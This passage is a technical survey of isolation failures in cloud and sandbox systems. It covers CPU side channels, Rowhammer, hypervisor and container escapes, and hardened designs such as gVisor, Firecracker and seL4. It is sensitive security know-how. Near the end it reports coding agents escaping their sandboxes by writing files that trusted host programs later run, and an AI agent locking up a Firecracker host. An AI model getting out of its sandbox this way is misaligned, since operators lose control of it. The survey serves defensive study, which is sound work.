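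The closest public case on a major cloud was an attack through containers. In 2021, researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed that they could reach other customers' containers in an Azure service. They exploited the 2019 flaw in an old version of runc, then weaknesses in how Azure had set up Kubernetes, and didn't have to break the hypervisor.

The lack of a confirmed case is meaningful evidence, because millions of people can rent a virtual machine and attack the host from inside it. The large providers employ security teams to look for such attacks and often receive fixes before the public does. An attacker who escapes may find nothing useful, since attackers have difficulty choosing which customers share their physical machine. Stealing a password or exploiting a badly configured account is usually an easier way to get a particular company's data.

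But a successful attack might never become public. The victim can't inspect the host, so usually only the provider could detect the escape, and it might not publish what it found. The ESXi kit may have existed for a year or more before anyone outside its developers' circle knew about the flaws. An attacker with a working KVM escape would have strong reason to use it rarely. Customers who share a host may also be able to steal each other's data through the processor's side channels, without breaking the hypervisor.

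## CPU side channels and Rowhammer

Programs separated by an isolation boundary usually share a processor and memory chips. Researchers have used this sharing to read secrets across boundaries ranging from language runtimes to virtual machines, often without finding a bug in the software that enforces them. They have also used Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips, to change another virtual machine's data. Despite many laboratory demonstrations, there is no well-documented case of a criminal or spy using either method against a cloud customer.

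### How a correct program can leak

A program often reaches a branch, where its next step depends on a value that has not yet arrived from memory. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) explains that the processor then guesses the next step and carries on, which is called speculative execution. This saves time if the guess is right, but if it is wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back to the branch.

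After the processor discards the results, the data it read while guessing may stay in its cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. Reading cached data takes much less time than reading main memory, so a program can time its own reads to work out what was already in the cache. If the discarded instructions used a secret to choose which location to read next, the program can infer the secret from which location was cached.

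Suppose a program checks that a requested position is inside a list before reading from it. After many valid requests, the processor predicts that the next one will be valid too. If it isn't, the processor may read past the end of the list before the check finishes. The check then fails and the program never returns the forbidden value, but the value can still leak through timing effects. An auditor would find no error in the program's logic, because the rules of the programming language don't cover these effects.

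### Spectre, Meltdown and L1TF

In a Spectre attack, the attacker manipulates the processor's predictions so that the victim's code speculatively reads data the victim is allowed to read. In a Meltdown attack, the attacker's code requests memory it isn't allowed to access, and the processor briefly supplies the data before blocking the access. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) sorted the known attacks into these two families and found six previously overlooked variants.

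L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), also called Foreshadow, belongs to the Meltdown family and was the first serious threat of this kind to virtual machines. It affects Intel server processors up to the Skylake generation. When a guest's page table contained an invalid entry, the processor stopped translating the address but still looked it up in the L1 data cache, the small cache inside each core. It skipped the second set of page tables, which the hypervisor uses to confine the guest. A guest could therefore read any host memory in that cache. Cyberus Technology's *L1 Terminal Fault Vulnerability* describes a demonstration that reliably read the hypervisor's memory this way.

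Newer processors fix L1TF in hardware. A complete fix on older ones would require switching off the processor's support for the second set of page tables, which *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, describes as too expensive for cloud providers. Providers chose two cheaper measures. They empty the L1 cache before a guest resumes, at least after the hypervisor has run code that might have left secrets there. They also use core scheduling, which prevents guests that don't trust each other from sharing a core through hyperthreads, the two streams of instructions that can run at once on one core and share its L1 cache.

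Together these measures stop one guest from reading another directly. But the hypervisor may still run on one hyperthread while the attacker's guest runs on the other. Linux developers doubted that anyone could exploit this brief overlap. *Speculative Dereferencing of Registers* (2020) described an early attack from a KVM guest that worked despite the recommended L1TF fixes, but only when the operator had turned off a separate Spectre fix. The researchers expected to find the weakness in Microsoft's Hyper-V as well but didn't.

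### Retbleed and VMScape

One widely used Spectre defence, retpoline, replaces a risky kind of jump with the return instruction, which normally ends a function. Its designers assumed that attackers couldn't control the processor's guesses about returns. *RETBLEED*, published in 2022, showed that they sometimes could, with an attack that read kernel memory at 219 bytes per second on a fully patched Intel Coffee Lake machine. The fixes slowed computers by up to 28%, according to SecurityWeek.

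Google's researchers later made the attack much faster on AMD's Zen 2 processors. SecPod, a security company, reports that their version read about 13 kilobytes per second and worked both from a process as restricted as Chrome's renderer and from inside a virtual machine. According to Kaspersky, Google stopped using those chips for some of its cloud tasks.

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape, an attack by a KVM guest on QEMU, the program that simulates the guest's devices. It affects AMD's Zen processors and several Intel generations. The guest and QEMU share the processor's branch predictor, which uses a record of past branches to guess upcoming ones. A malicious guest could fill that record with misleading entries and make QEMU speculatively expose its own memory.

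On an AMD Zen 4 machine, VMScape read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second and took 1,092 seconds, about 18 minutes, to find and extract a disk-encryption key (SecurityWeek's *VMScape*). SC Media reports an accuracy of 98.7% and a success rate of 43%. Each virtual machine has its own QEMU process, so reading that process is a smaller breach than reading another customer's guest, though QEMU may hold keys that the guest should never see.

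The Linux kernel already cleared the branch predictor when it switched between some processes. The kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page explains that QEMU can run straight after the guest without such a switch, so this defence never took effect. The fix clears the predictor before QEMU resumes. It typically reduces performance by about 1%, according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*.

### L1TF Reloaded

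Hertogh's team, from the VUSec group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and the University of Birmingham, tested whether such attacks work on commercial clouds. They rented ordinary virtual machines from Amazon and Google, which had agreed to the tests but gave the team no inside information. To protect other customers, the team also rented the entire physical machines that ran them. Both companies confirmed that these physical machines used the same hardware and software as their shared ones.

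The team's attack, L1TF Reloaded, combined L1TF with a fragment of code in KVM that could speculatively load any of the host's memory into the L1 cache. The fragment couldn't reveal the data by itself, so developers considered such code harmless. Google had tried to remove all such code from KVM in 2020, but the team found a usable fragment in a few hours of reading. One of the attacker's hyperthreads triggered the fragment while the other used L1TF to read the cache. Core scheduling helped the attacker by placing both threads on the same core.

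On Google's N1 machines, the attack extracted the private key of a web server in another virtual machine in 25 of 28 runs. An attacker with this key could impersonate the website. On Amazon's C5 machines, the attack could read host data but not other guests' data, because Amazon keeps guests' memory out of the hypervisor's address space. Google paid the team $151,515, the highest tier of its cloud bounty, according to SecurityWeek.

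Amazon and Google both installed a patch for the code fragment. Google also adopted address space isolation, which keeps sensitive memory out of the hypervisor's reach except when it needs full access. Hertogh and colleagues don't report measurements of either change's effect on performance. They estimate from public specifications that 4 of Amazon's 10 general-purpose Intel machine types and 4 of Google's 20 Intel types may still run on processors with the L1TF flaw.

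### How long it takes to steal a key

L1TF Reloaded read about one byte per second. The secret part of the web server's key consists of two prime numbers totalling 256 bytes, so an attacker who knew their location could in theory read them in just over four minutes. This step took about 24 minutes on Google's cloud, where about half the bytes came out wrong because of a defence that Google hasn't made public, so the attackers probably had to read many of them repeatedly. They could check the result easily, since a number with a wrong byte is very unlikely to be prime.

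Finding the key is much harder. The team assumed the Google machine had 825 gigabytes of memory. Reading all of it at one byte per second would take about 26,000 years, and Google's faster version of Retbleed would still take about two years.

The attackers avoided this by following the kernel's records, which contain the addresses of other records. These led from the record of their own virtual machine to the host's list of processes, then to the victim's page tables and finally to the web server's memory. The successful runs took 14.2 hours on average.

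| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Find the physical address from which to start reading | 10.9 hours |
| Find the victim's virtual machine | 2.6 hours |
| Find the web server inside it | 0.3 hours |
| Read the key | 0.4 hours |

The first stage depended heavily on luck and took from half an hour to three days. Attackers also need a predictable target. The team knew where this web server stores its key, and says that recognisable markers around the key would otherwise have helped them find it. A secret in an unfamiliar program might take far longer to find.

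### Attacks published in 2026

The newest attacks are still slow, but they work against many kinds of boundary. Cloudflare, a network company, runs different customers' JavaScript in one process, separated only by the language runtime. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes a Spectre attack that read a login token from another customer's script at up to 12 bits per second, 360 times faster than earlier work on the same service. Cloudflare limits each script's processor time, but the researchers kept one running for more than 20 hours.

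Two attacks targeted the boundary between ordinary programs and the Linux kernel. Antipov (2026), in *18 минут и пароль root у хакеров*, reported that TONTOU read 5.47 bytes per second and obtained data about the root password in 18 minutes. Branch Target Reuse, from VUSec, exploits compilers that produce machine code while a program is running. Browsers, language runtimes and the kernel all contain such compilers, and Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, lists all three as targets. Underhill (2026), in *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes*, reported that Branch Target Reuse obtained a scrambled copy of the Linux root password in minutes. An attacker would still have to guess the password that matches it.

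LoongLeak affects processors from the Chinese company Loongson and can leak the host's data to containers and virtual machines. No software update can fix it. SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) says owners must replace the hardware or turn off hyperthreading. These chips are rare outside China, so the attack matters mostly to Chinese organisations.

Two sets of flaws from November expose data but don't let a guest escape its virtual machine. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) describes a leak between processes inside virtual machines. Mior and SKYFALL let a malicious host steal from AMD's confidential virtual machines, which encrypt a guest's memory to protect it from the cloud provider (The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026)).

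### Rowhammer

Spectre, Meltdown and L1TF only read memory, whereas a Rowhammer attack changes it. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charges drain away, so the chip refreshes them many times a second. If a program accesses one row often enough between refreshes, it disturbs the neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. Those rows may belong to another program or virtual machine. The kernel and hypervisor detect no violation, because the attacker accesses only its own memory.

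Researchers in Amsterdam and Leuven used Rowhammer in 2016 to attack one virtual machine from another. Their attack, Flip Feng Shui, depended on memory deduplication, in which the host saves space by keeping a single copy of identical data from different guests. The attacker's guest created a copy of data it expected the victim to have, such as the public key that controls who can log in. After the host merged the two copies, the attacker flipped a bit in the shared one. The altered key was mathematically weak, so the attacker could calculate the matching private key and log in to the victim's machine. Operators have since disabled deduplication between guests for security reasons, so the attack no longer works on a typical cloud host.

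Memory makers added circuits that look for heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google defeated this defence on DDR5, the current generation of main memory, with an attack called Phoenix. They tested 15 modules from SK Hynix, one of the largest manufacturers, and flipped bits in all of them. On a desktop computer with an AMD Zen 4 processor and default settings, they gained root access in as little as 109 seconds. On 73% of the modules, they found bit flips that could corrupt the login keys of a virtual machine on the same host. Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped the attack but slowed the computer by 8.4%. Phoenix is good evidence that DDR5 doesn't solve the problem, but the researchers didn't demonstrate it on a commercial cloud, where the modules and memory layout may differ.

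Rowhammer can also flip bits in the dedicated memory of graphics processors (GPUs). In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto used an attack called GPUHammer to produce eight flips on an Nvidia A6000. A single flip in a neural network's stored numbers could reduce its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Turning on error correction prevents this, because the GPU then stores extra bits that let it repair a single flip. Error correction slows AI models by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the GPU's memory.

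In April 2026 the Toronto group went further with GPUBreach. The attack corrupted the GPU's page tables to give an ordinary program access to all of the GPU's memory, then exploited bugs in Nvidia's driver to gain root on the computer. Two other groups published similar attacks that month, but theirs worked only if the operator had turned off the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach. All these attacks require the ability to run code on the GPU. Containers for AI work often have that ability, so GPUBreach is more relevant to them than most Rowhammer research is.

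### Why confirmed attacks are scarce

Hertogh and colleagues knew of no earlier reports of realistic attacks of this kind on commercial clouds, seven years after researchers disclosed Spectre and L1TF. L1TF Reloaded is strong evidence that such attacks can work outside a laboratory, although some engineers conclude that they are too noisy. Hertogh's team added virtual machines that constantly disturbed the cache, disk and network, and had another computer contact the victim's web server 100 times a second. The attack succeeded in all ten runs and took 15.2 hours on average, about an hour longer than on a quiet machine. Other attacks may be less robust. VMScape failed more often than it worked, even in the laboratory.

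Kaspersky argues that attackers often have simpler routes. A software flaw can give them far more data at once. In November 2026, researchers used a flaw in KVM to read 127 gigabytes of a host's memory at the cloud company DigitalOcean (The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026)). L1TF Reloaded would need about 4,000 years to read as much. Like a hypervisor escape, it affects only customers who happen to share the attacker's host.

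But a successful attack might also go unnoticed. Hertogh's team attacked Amazon's and Google's machines for several months, and neither company's monitoring detected it, even though Google had been looking for certain L1TF attacks since 2018. Cloudflare found no signs that anyone had exploited the weakness in its service, but this is only weak reassurance because the researchers had designed their attack to evade a published method for detecting Spectre. Rowhammer may be easier to spot, since it can crash machines and many servers log the memory errors they correct.

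Ordinary criminals don't use these attacks, probably because they have easier methods. That explanation is less convincing for an intelligence agency that wants a few valuable keys and can wait. Because the attacks are poorly detected, there is little public evidence about whether such an agency uses them.

### Removing the sharing

The most reliable defence is to keep untrusted programs off hardware that handles sensitive data. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gives most virtual machines their own processor cores for as long as they run, so different customers never share an L1 cache. Its cheaper burstable machines may use the same core at different times, and the hypervisor clears leftover data between them. Some machine sizes share the larger L3 cache with other customers. Customers who want to avoid this can choose a size that fills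 a whole section of the processor, or pay for their own physical machine.

Dedicated cores leave two important gaps. The first is that the hypervisor still runs on the guest's core, which is how L1TF Reloaded got past the separation between customers. Amazon's customers were safe because the hypervisor couldn't access their memory. Hertogh and colleagues also describe Quarantine, a design that moves the hypervisor to separate cores, but nobody has reported how well it performs with more than one virtual machine. The second gap is Rowhammer, since two guests on different cores may still have neighbouring rows in the same memory chip.

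A dedicated machine closes both gaps between customers, since no other customer's data is on it. It doesn't protect the host, so an attacker could still read the operator's passwords and keys, or use leaked memory addresses to make a software exploit more reliable. An operator who runs untrusted code this way should therefore keep valuable credentials off the machine.

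## gVisor, Firecracker and seL4

An operator who can't give every untrusted program its own machine can limit how much of the host each program can reach. Google's gVisor puts a substitute kernel between a container and the host. Amazon's Firecracker runs each workload in a microVM with very few devices. seL4 is a small kernel with a mathematical proof that its code behaves as specified. All three have better public records than ordinary containers, although attackers have had fewer reasons to target them.

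### gVisor's substitute kernel

gVisor gives each sandbox its own kernel, the Sentry, which runs as an ordinary process on the host. Its developers rewrote much of Linux from scratch in Go, a memory-safe language, including its file systems and network code. The Sentry intercepts each system call from the contained program and works out the answer itself. If the program asks for its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in a private list and the host's kernel isn't involved.

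Some requests need the host's help, such as pausing one process until another sends it data. The Sentry then makes its own system call and never passes the program's call through. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry can't create network sockets on the host unless the operator turns on host networking. A separate process, the Gofer, manages the container's files and passes handles to the Sentry, much as Chrome's browser process does for a renderer. The Sentry can open host files itself only when an option called directfs is enabled, which has been the default since 2023.

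An attacker therefore usually needs two exploits, one to take over the Sentry and another to attack the host's kernel through the few calls the Sentry can make. The two kernels share no code, so a flaw in Linux is unlikely to exist in the Sentry. Brewer reported in *gVisor* that a newly disclosed Linux flaw had not affected users of Google's cloud products that run on gVisor.

The Linux flaw Copy Fail largely doesn't affect gVisor, because the Sentry doesn't forward the kind of request involved, according to *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026). But *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), which examined leaks through the page cache, notes that gVisor doesn't necessarily make private copies of files stored on the host. Two sandboxes may therefore still share cached data, even though neither can use Copy Fail to change it.

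The Sentry has also grown. It supported 237 system calls in 2019, according to gVisor (2019), and 260 in a January 2021 release, according to *G-Fuzz* (2024). Each added system call lets more programs run but exposes more of the Sentry's code to attackers.

### gVisor's record and cost

Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted three CVEs for gVisor in the two years to 20 May 2026, none of them an escape. Two leaked information; in one, weak random numbers in the network code could reveal a sandbox's local network address and an identifier for that run of the machine. The third let an ordinary user inside the sandbox read restricted files there, and releasealert.dev's *google/gvisor* lists it with a severity score of 7.8. The only gVisor flaw they class as an escape dates from 2018, when a gap in the Sentry's restrictions let sandboxed code rename files on the host.

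This count omits some flaws that would matter to an attacker. According to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, the developers don't normally assign a CVE to a flaw whose effects stay inside one sandbox. A flaw that let an attacker take over the Sentry but go no further might therefore never get a CVE, even though it would bring the attacker partway to an escape.

gVisor's developers also tend to fix flaws long before announcing them. For four recent CVEs, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the fix came out between 165 and 458 days before the public notice. Operators who always run the newest version got the fixes early, but those who wait for a security notice before updating stayed exposed for months, while anyone could read the fix in the public code.

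gVisor mainly costs speed. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) reports high overheads for system calls and slower input and output. Operators can speed up networking for some programs by letting the Sentry use the host's network code, but gVisor (2020) warns that this enlarges the host's attack surface.

Compatibility is less of a problem than it was. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) describe how the Chinese technology company runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents. They compared gVisor with ordinary containers in 74,379 paired runs. After they fixed the problems they found, the success rates were 86.91% for gVisor and 86.78% for ordinary containers. Tencent runs these sandboxes inside ordinary virtual machines, so an attacker who got out of gVisor would still have to escape from the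 virtual machine.

### Firecracker's microVMs

Amazon built Firecracker for cloud services that run short tasks for many customers on the same machine, and has used it in production since 2018. It works with KVM in place of QEMU and simulates only a few devices, such as a disk and a network card. Jain's *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020) put its size at about 50,000 lines of Rust, a memory-safe language, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov put it at 85,000 by 2026. Neither figure includes KVM or the rest of the host's kernel, which must also work correctly to contain an attacker.

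A companion program, the jailer, confines the Firecracker process with the Linux features used to build containers. If an attacker in the guest took over Firecracker through a bug in an emulated device, the jailer would still confine them, and they would need another exploit to control the host.

Jain repeats the developers' claims that a microVM adds less than 5 megabytes of memory and starts running a customer's code within 125 milliseconds, which is fast enough to use a new microVM for each task. Firecracker runs only a few kinds of guest system, mainly Linux. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) notes that it also handles disk requests one at a time, which makes it slower than QEMU for programs that use the disk heavily.

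Amazon published two Firecracker flaws in 2026. The more serious was an out-of-bounds write in one of the ways a guest communicates with its devices. Andronchik and Lokhmakov list its severity as 8.7. A guest with root access could crash the Firecracker process and might be able to run code on the host. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) adds that the flaw is exploitable only if the operator has switched on an optional feature, and that running code requires further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. Anthropic reported the flaw, and no Amazon service was affected. GCVE (2026) lists no known exploitation.

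The other flaw, rated 6.0 for severity, was in the jailer and could let a user overwrite files on the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov class it as an escape, but this seems too strong. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) explains that Amazon's services were safe because they restrict access to the host and to the jailer's folder. The attacker therefore already needs some access to the host, which code in a guest doesn't have.

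Nobody had published a complete escape through either flaw when Andronchik and Lokhmakov compiled their record. But writing a microVM in Rust doesn't rule out memory corruption, since developers can switch off some of Rust's checks when they need direct control of memory. In May 2026, the developers of Cloud Hypervisor, a similar program also written in Rust, fixed a use-after-free in its simulated disk. They warned that the flaw, which had a severity score of 8.9, could lead to a full escape.

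Firecracker's CVE count also leaves out flaws in KVM, such as those behind Kim's escapes. An AI agent tested by Trail of Bits locked up a Firecracker host through flaws in the Linux kernel, but it did not escape.

### How much of the host they still use

Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured five products that run code for AI agents, all on the same kind of host. The table compares gVisor with E2B, which uses Firecracker, and Daytona, which uses ordinary containers. The light test printed a line of text, and the heavy test loaded two data-analysis libraries.

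| Measurement | Daytona (container) | gVisor | E2B (Firecracker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host system calls allowed | No filter | 84 | 55 |
| Different host calls used, light test | 57 | 33 | 13 |
| Different host calls used, heavy test | 62 | 41 | 13 |
| Details of the host revealed, out of 28 checks | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The heavier workload did not change the variety of system calls Firecracker made, because the guest's own kernel handled most of the work. Daytona is an unusually weak example of a container because it ran each one with full privileges, which disabled Docker's normal system call filter. A default Docker container would have done better, but its filter still allows 361 system calls, more than four times as many as gVisor's.

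The researchers also checked whether contained code could reach 14 kernel features that past exploits have used. It reached 5 in gVisor, 7 in Firecracker and 11 in Daytona. These numbers are harder to compare because code in a microVM usually reaches these features in the guest's kernel, where a successful exploit doesn't affect the host.

*A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) recorded which host kernel functions ran while each platform did the same work. Firecracker called into the host kernel more often than any other platform, including QEMU, and gVisor used more functions than the researchers had expected. They concluded that Firecracker exposes a much wider interface to the host than QEMU does, although they thought Firecracker's layers of defence were probably better.

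The two studies don't contradict each other. One permitted system call can trigger hundreds of functions in the kernel, where KVM also runs. A filter doesn't protect against flaws in the kernel code that allowed calls reach. The 2021 results also come from old versions, and they show which code ordinary programs use. An attacker might look for very different code.

### Processor leaks under Firecracker

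Amazon designed Firecracker to protect customers on shared hardware against both break-ins and covert channels. In *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (2023), Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues tested this protection on a server with an Intel Skylake processor. They ran existing demonstration programs for several processor attacks both directly on the machine and between Firecracker microVMs.

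Firecracker made little difference to Medusa, a group of attacks that read data left behind in small buffers inside a processor core. In the team's tests with all the kernel's defences switched off, four of six combinations of attack and victim program leaked data on the bare machine, and five leaked data between microVMs. The fifth worked only under Firecracker, probably because of the way virtual machines translate memory addresses.

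Turning off hyperthreading, as Amazon's published advice recommended, didn't stop the extra attack. A defence in the host's kernel stopped it. Most versions of Linux turn this defence on by default, but Amazon's recommendations didn't mention it. Some Spectre attacks also kept working after the team had followed all of Amazon's advice.

Amazon replied that additional measures protected its own services, but it agreed that Firecracker provides no protection of this kind by itself and planned to update its recommendations. The study is therefore stronger evidence about companies that set up Firecracker themselves than about Amazon's cloud. The victim programs in the Medusa tests were simple ones that repeatedly wrote known data, so the tests show that a leak exists but not how long stealing a real password would take.

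gVisor has the same limitation. Its developers state that it doesn't protect against Spectre and similar attacks, because the contained program uses the real processor directly. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024) studied another leak that affects both designs, in which an attacker watches changes in the processor's speed to recognise what other sandboxes are running.

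### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only what requires full privileges. It divides up memory and processor time and passes messages between programs. Drivers, file systems and network code run outside it as ordinary processes, so a flaw in a driver doesn't give an attacker control of the kernel. A program can use an object, such as a block of memory, only if it holds a capability for it, which in seL4 means an unforgeable token that grants particular rights.

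In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues described a proof covering about 8,700 lines of C. They wrote a precise mathematical specification of what each kernel operation should do, then proved that the C code can only behave in ways the specification allows. A program called a proof checker verified each step. If the proof's assumptions hold, the C code can't contain a buffer overflow or a use-after-free, because the specification doesn't allow their effects. Testing and other checks had found 16 defects in the code before the proof, and work on the proof uncovered another 144.

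Some later proofs show that a program can't change data without the right capability (integrity) and can't learn another program's data through the kernel's ordinary operations (confidentiality). Another connects the C code to the machine code that the processor runs, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the result unnoticed.

These proofs apply to particular versions of the kernel. By 2024, the versions for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors had the most complete proofs. For 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, the proof covered only whether the C code matched its specification. No proof covered the version that runs on several processor cores, which a cloud server would need. seL4's developers have fixed bugs in versions and features that the proofs didn't cover.

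Even a fully verified version of seL4 depends on the assumptions that the hardware behaves as its manual describes, that the start-up code and a small amount of hand-written assembly code are correct, and that hardware or trusted drivers control any devices that can write directly to memory. Meltdown broke the assumption about hardware behavior in 2018, and seL4's developers, like Linux's, had to change the Intel version to stop programs from reading the kernel's memory.

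seL4 itself is fast, but few existing programs can run on it directly. Operators have to rewrite their software or run it in a Linux virtual machine on top of seL4. The Linux guest then has all its usual flaws, and seL4 only keeps an attacker who exploits them from reaching the other parts of the system.

### The HACMS helicopter

The best-known attack on an seL4 system took place in HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The target was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Hartnett (2016) reported in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* that at the start of the programme, a red team of hackers hired to attack the system could easily have taken over the helicopter.

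Engineers then rebuilt important parts of the helicopter's software and used seL4 to divide its mission computer into separate compartments. In 2015, the red team received access to the compartment that ran the camera. The team had six weeks and far more knowledge of the system than a real attacker would normally have, but they couldn't break out of the compartment or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

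This is good evidence because the hackers started with code running inside the boundary, as an untrusted program or AI agent would. But the test involved only one team and one system. The result also reflects how carefully the engineers had divided up the software, since seL4 would have allowed an attack through any connection they had wrongly permitted. In 2021, DARPA took a small drone, built with similar methods, to the hacking conference DEF CON, and nobody there broke into it either.

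### Closing timing leaks

seL4's proof of confidentiality doesn't cover timing, so two programs that seL4 separates correctly could still leak data through a shared cache. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019) describes an experimental version of seL4 designed to prevent this. It gives each compartment its own section of the shared cache and its own copy of the kernel. When the processor switches between compartments, the kernel clears the caches and predictors inside the core, then waits so that every switch takes the same time.

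This closed most of the leaks the researchers tested on Arm and Intel processors, with a modest loss of speed. A few remained because the processor kept hidden records of past activity that software could not clear. The method also can't separate two programs running on hyperthreads of the same core, so an operator has to let only programs that trust each other share a core this way. A complete solution needs chip makers to provide a reliable way to reset everything that programs share.

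### Strength or fewer attackers

The three clean records have no single explanation. gVisor probably has the best-tested code of its kind. Of the five sandbox engines Andronchik and Lokhmakov studied, only gVisor had continuous public fuzzing, and *G-Fuzz* describes a separate tool built specifically to search it for flaws. Large companies also run it on hostile code every day. Modal, a cloud platform that was not breached during an incident involving OpenAI's agents, isolates such code with either gVisor or virtual machines.

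Firecracker's strength is harder to judge from outside. Its public code includes no fuzzer, although Amazon may well run one privately, since its engineers found a KVM flaw by fuzzing. No escape from Firecracker has been made public, even though criminals and researchers can rent access to it cheaply through Amazon's services and an escape would be very valuable. That is stronger evidence of its strength than the lack of entries for the $100,000 Firecracker prize at Pwn2Own.

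libkrun, a microVM engine with no published CVEs at all, shows how misleading a clean record can be. Andronchik and Lokhmakov refused to rank it, because it had no public fuzzing and far fewer followers than Firecracker. They thought the most likely explanation was that bugs existed and nobody had looked for them.

seL4 has attracted even fewer attackers than gVisor or Firecracker, since hardly any cloud services or personal computers use it. But its case rests much less on its record. A proof covers all the inputs that an attacker might try, including those nobody has thought of, so it would be just as valid if no one had ever attacked seL4. Attackers could still succeed where an assumption fails or in code the proof doesn't cover, and for those parts, the small number of attempts is a real gap in the evidence.

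### The falling cost of proof

Few developers followed seL4's example, because the proof took so much work. Klein and colleagues put it at about 20 person-years, including nine spent on reusable methods and tools. They estimated that a second, similar kernel would take about six. Even six person-years is a lot of work for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and Firecracker has about 85,000.

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude sometimes found bugs it had to fix before it could complete a proof. A proof checker verifies the results, so users don't have to trust Claude's reasoning.

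Klein and colleagues proved that the whole seL4 kernel does what its specification requires, whereas Claude mostly proved selected properties. For one library for RISC-V chips, the proof shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error, but only for inputs up to a fixed size and with only one thread running. Still, memory errors account for many escapes from browsers and virtual machines, so even this narrower kind of proof would be useful for a simulated network card or disk.

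Someone still has to decide what to prove and keep the proof up to date. Engineers had verified part of Wasmtime's compiler, but a critical sandbox escape bug got in when the code changed without a matching update to the verified model. Proofs that took less work should help with this, because developers could repeat them with every release. They would help less with a kernel like Linux, which has no complete specification of what the code is supposed to do.

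## Misconfiguration and permitted connections

Even a flawless kernel or hypervisor can't protect a host whose operator has given contained code permission to control it. Security companies often claim that isolation fails this way more often than through new exploits. Tenable, which sells software for finding risky cloud settings, made a related claim about exposed cloud data, rather than escapes, when it announced its 2024 survey. Its chief product officer, Shai Morag, said that misconfigurations and excessive permissions were in many cases the highest risk. Records of real attacks support the idea that most intruders need no novel exploit, but they contain much less information about how many of those intruders crossed an isolation boundary.

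### Settings that open a container

Privileged mode switches off most of a container's limits. Operators use it for software that manages a server's network or hardware. The container gets all of root's capabilities, loses its system call filter and can use the host's devices, including its disks. Namespaces still hide the host's files, but root inside the container can get the same data by accessing the disk directly. Hive Security, a security blog, calls escapes from privileged containers "trivial".

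Docker's main program runs as root on the host and takes commands through a control socket, a special file that other programs can write to. Some operators attach this file to a container so that monitoring or build tools inside can manage other containers. Any code in that container can then use the socket to start a new container with full privileges and the host's files attached. No patch can close this route, because Docker is working as its developers intended.

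Giving a container write access to a host directory is fairly safe if the directory holds only data. The danger comes from files that a host program will later run or apply, such as start-up scripts and settings. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported this problem in four tools that let AI agents work on a developer's code: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent could escape just by writing something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe. This is hard to avoid with coding agents, since developers want to run the code the agents write.

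Kubernetes groups containers into pods and takes its instructions through a program called the API server. By default, each pod holds a token for a service account, whose permissions determine what the pod's code can do through the API server. If the account can create pods, the code can request a privileged pod and take over the server that pod runs on, unless the operator has separately blocked privileged pods. An account with "cluster-admin" rights controls the whole cluster, which is the group of servers that Kubernetes manages.

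Cloud virtual machines get temporary credentials from a metadata service, which programs on the machine reach at an internal address. An attacker in a container that can reach this address may be able to collect the machine's credentials and use them to read the company's stored data or start new machines. A newer version of Amazon's service requires a session token first, which stops attackers who can only trick a web application into forwarding a simple request, but code running inside the container may still be able to get the token. According to *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025), about half of Amazon's virtual machines enforced the newer version in 2025.

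Replacing the container with gVisor or a microVM would remove most of the danger of privileged mode, but it wouldn't limit what an attacker could do with Kubernetes permissions or cloud credentials. A program can use a powerful token from inside a Firecracker microVM just as well as from inside a container.

### How common these settings are

Most of the available figures on misconfiguration come from companies that sell products to fix it. Tenable's *Cloud Risk Report 2024* (2025) found that 44% of organisations ran privileged containers and 58% had given some users cluster-admin rights. The 44% includes organisations with only one privileged container, which may be a networking tool they have good reason to run. The figures are also about two years old.

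The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published an older scan of more than 10,000 Kubernetes clusters. Every cluster had at least one misconfiguration, and 65% had a high-severity one. Privileged containers were among the five most common problems. The 100% result probably reflects the length of the checklist more than the clusters' condition, but half of the clusters failed 14 or more checks.

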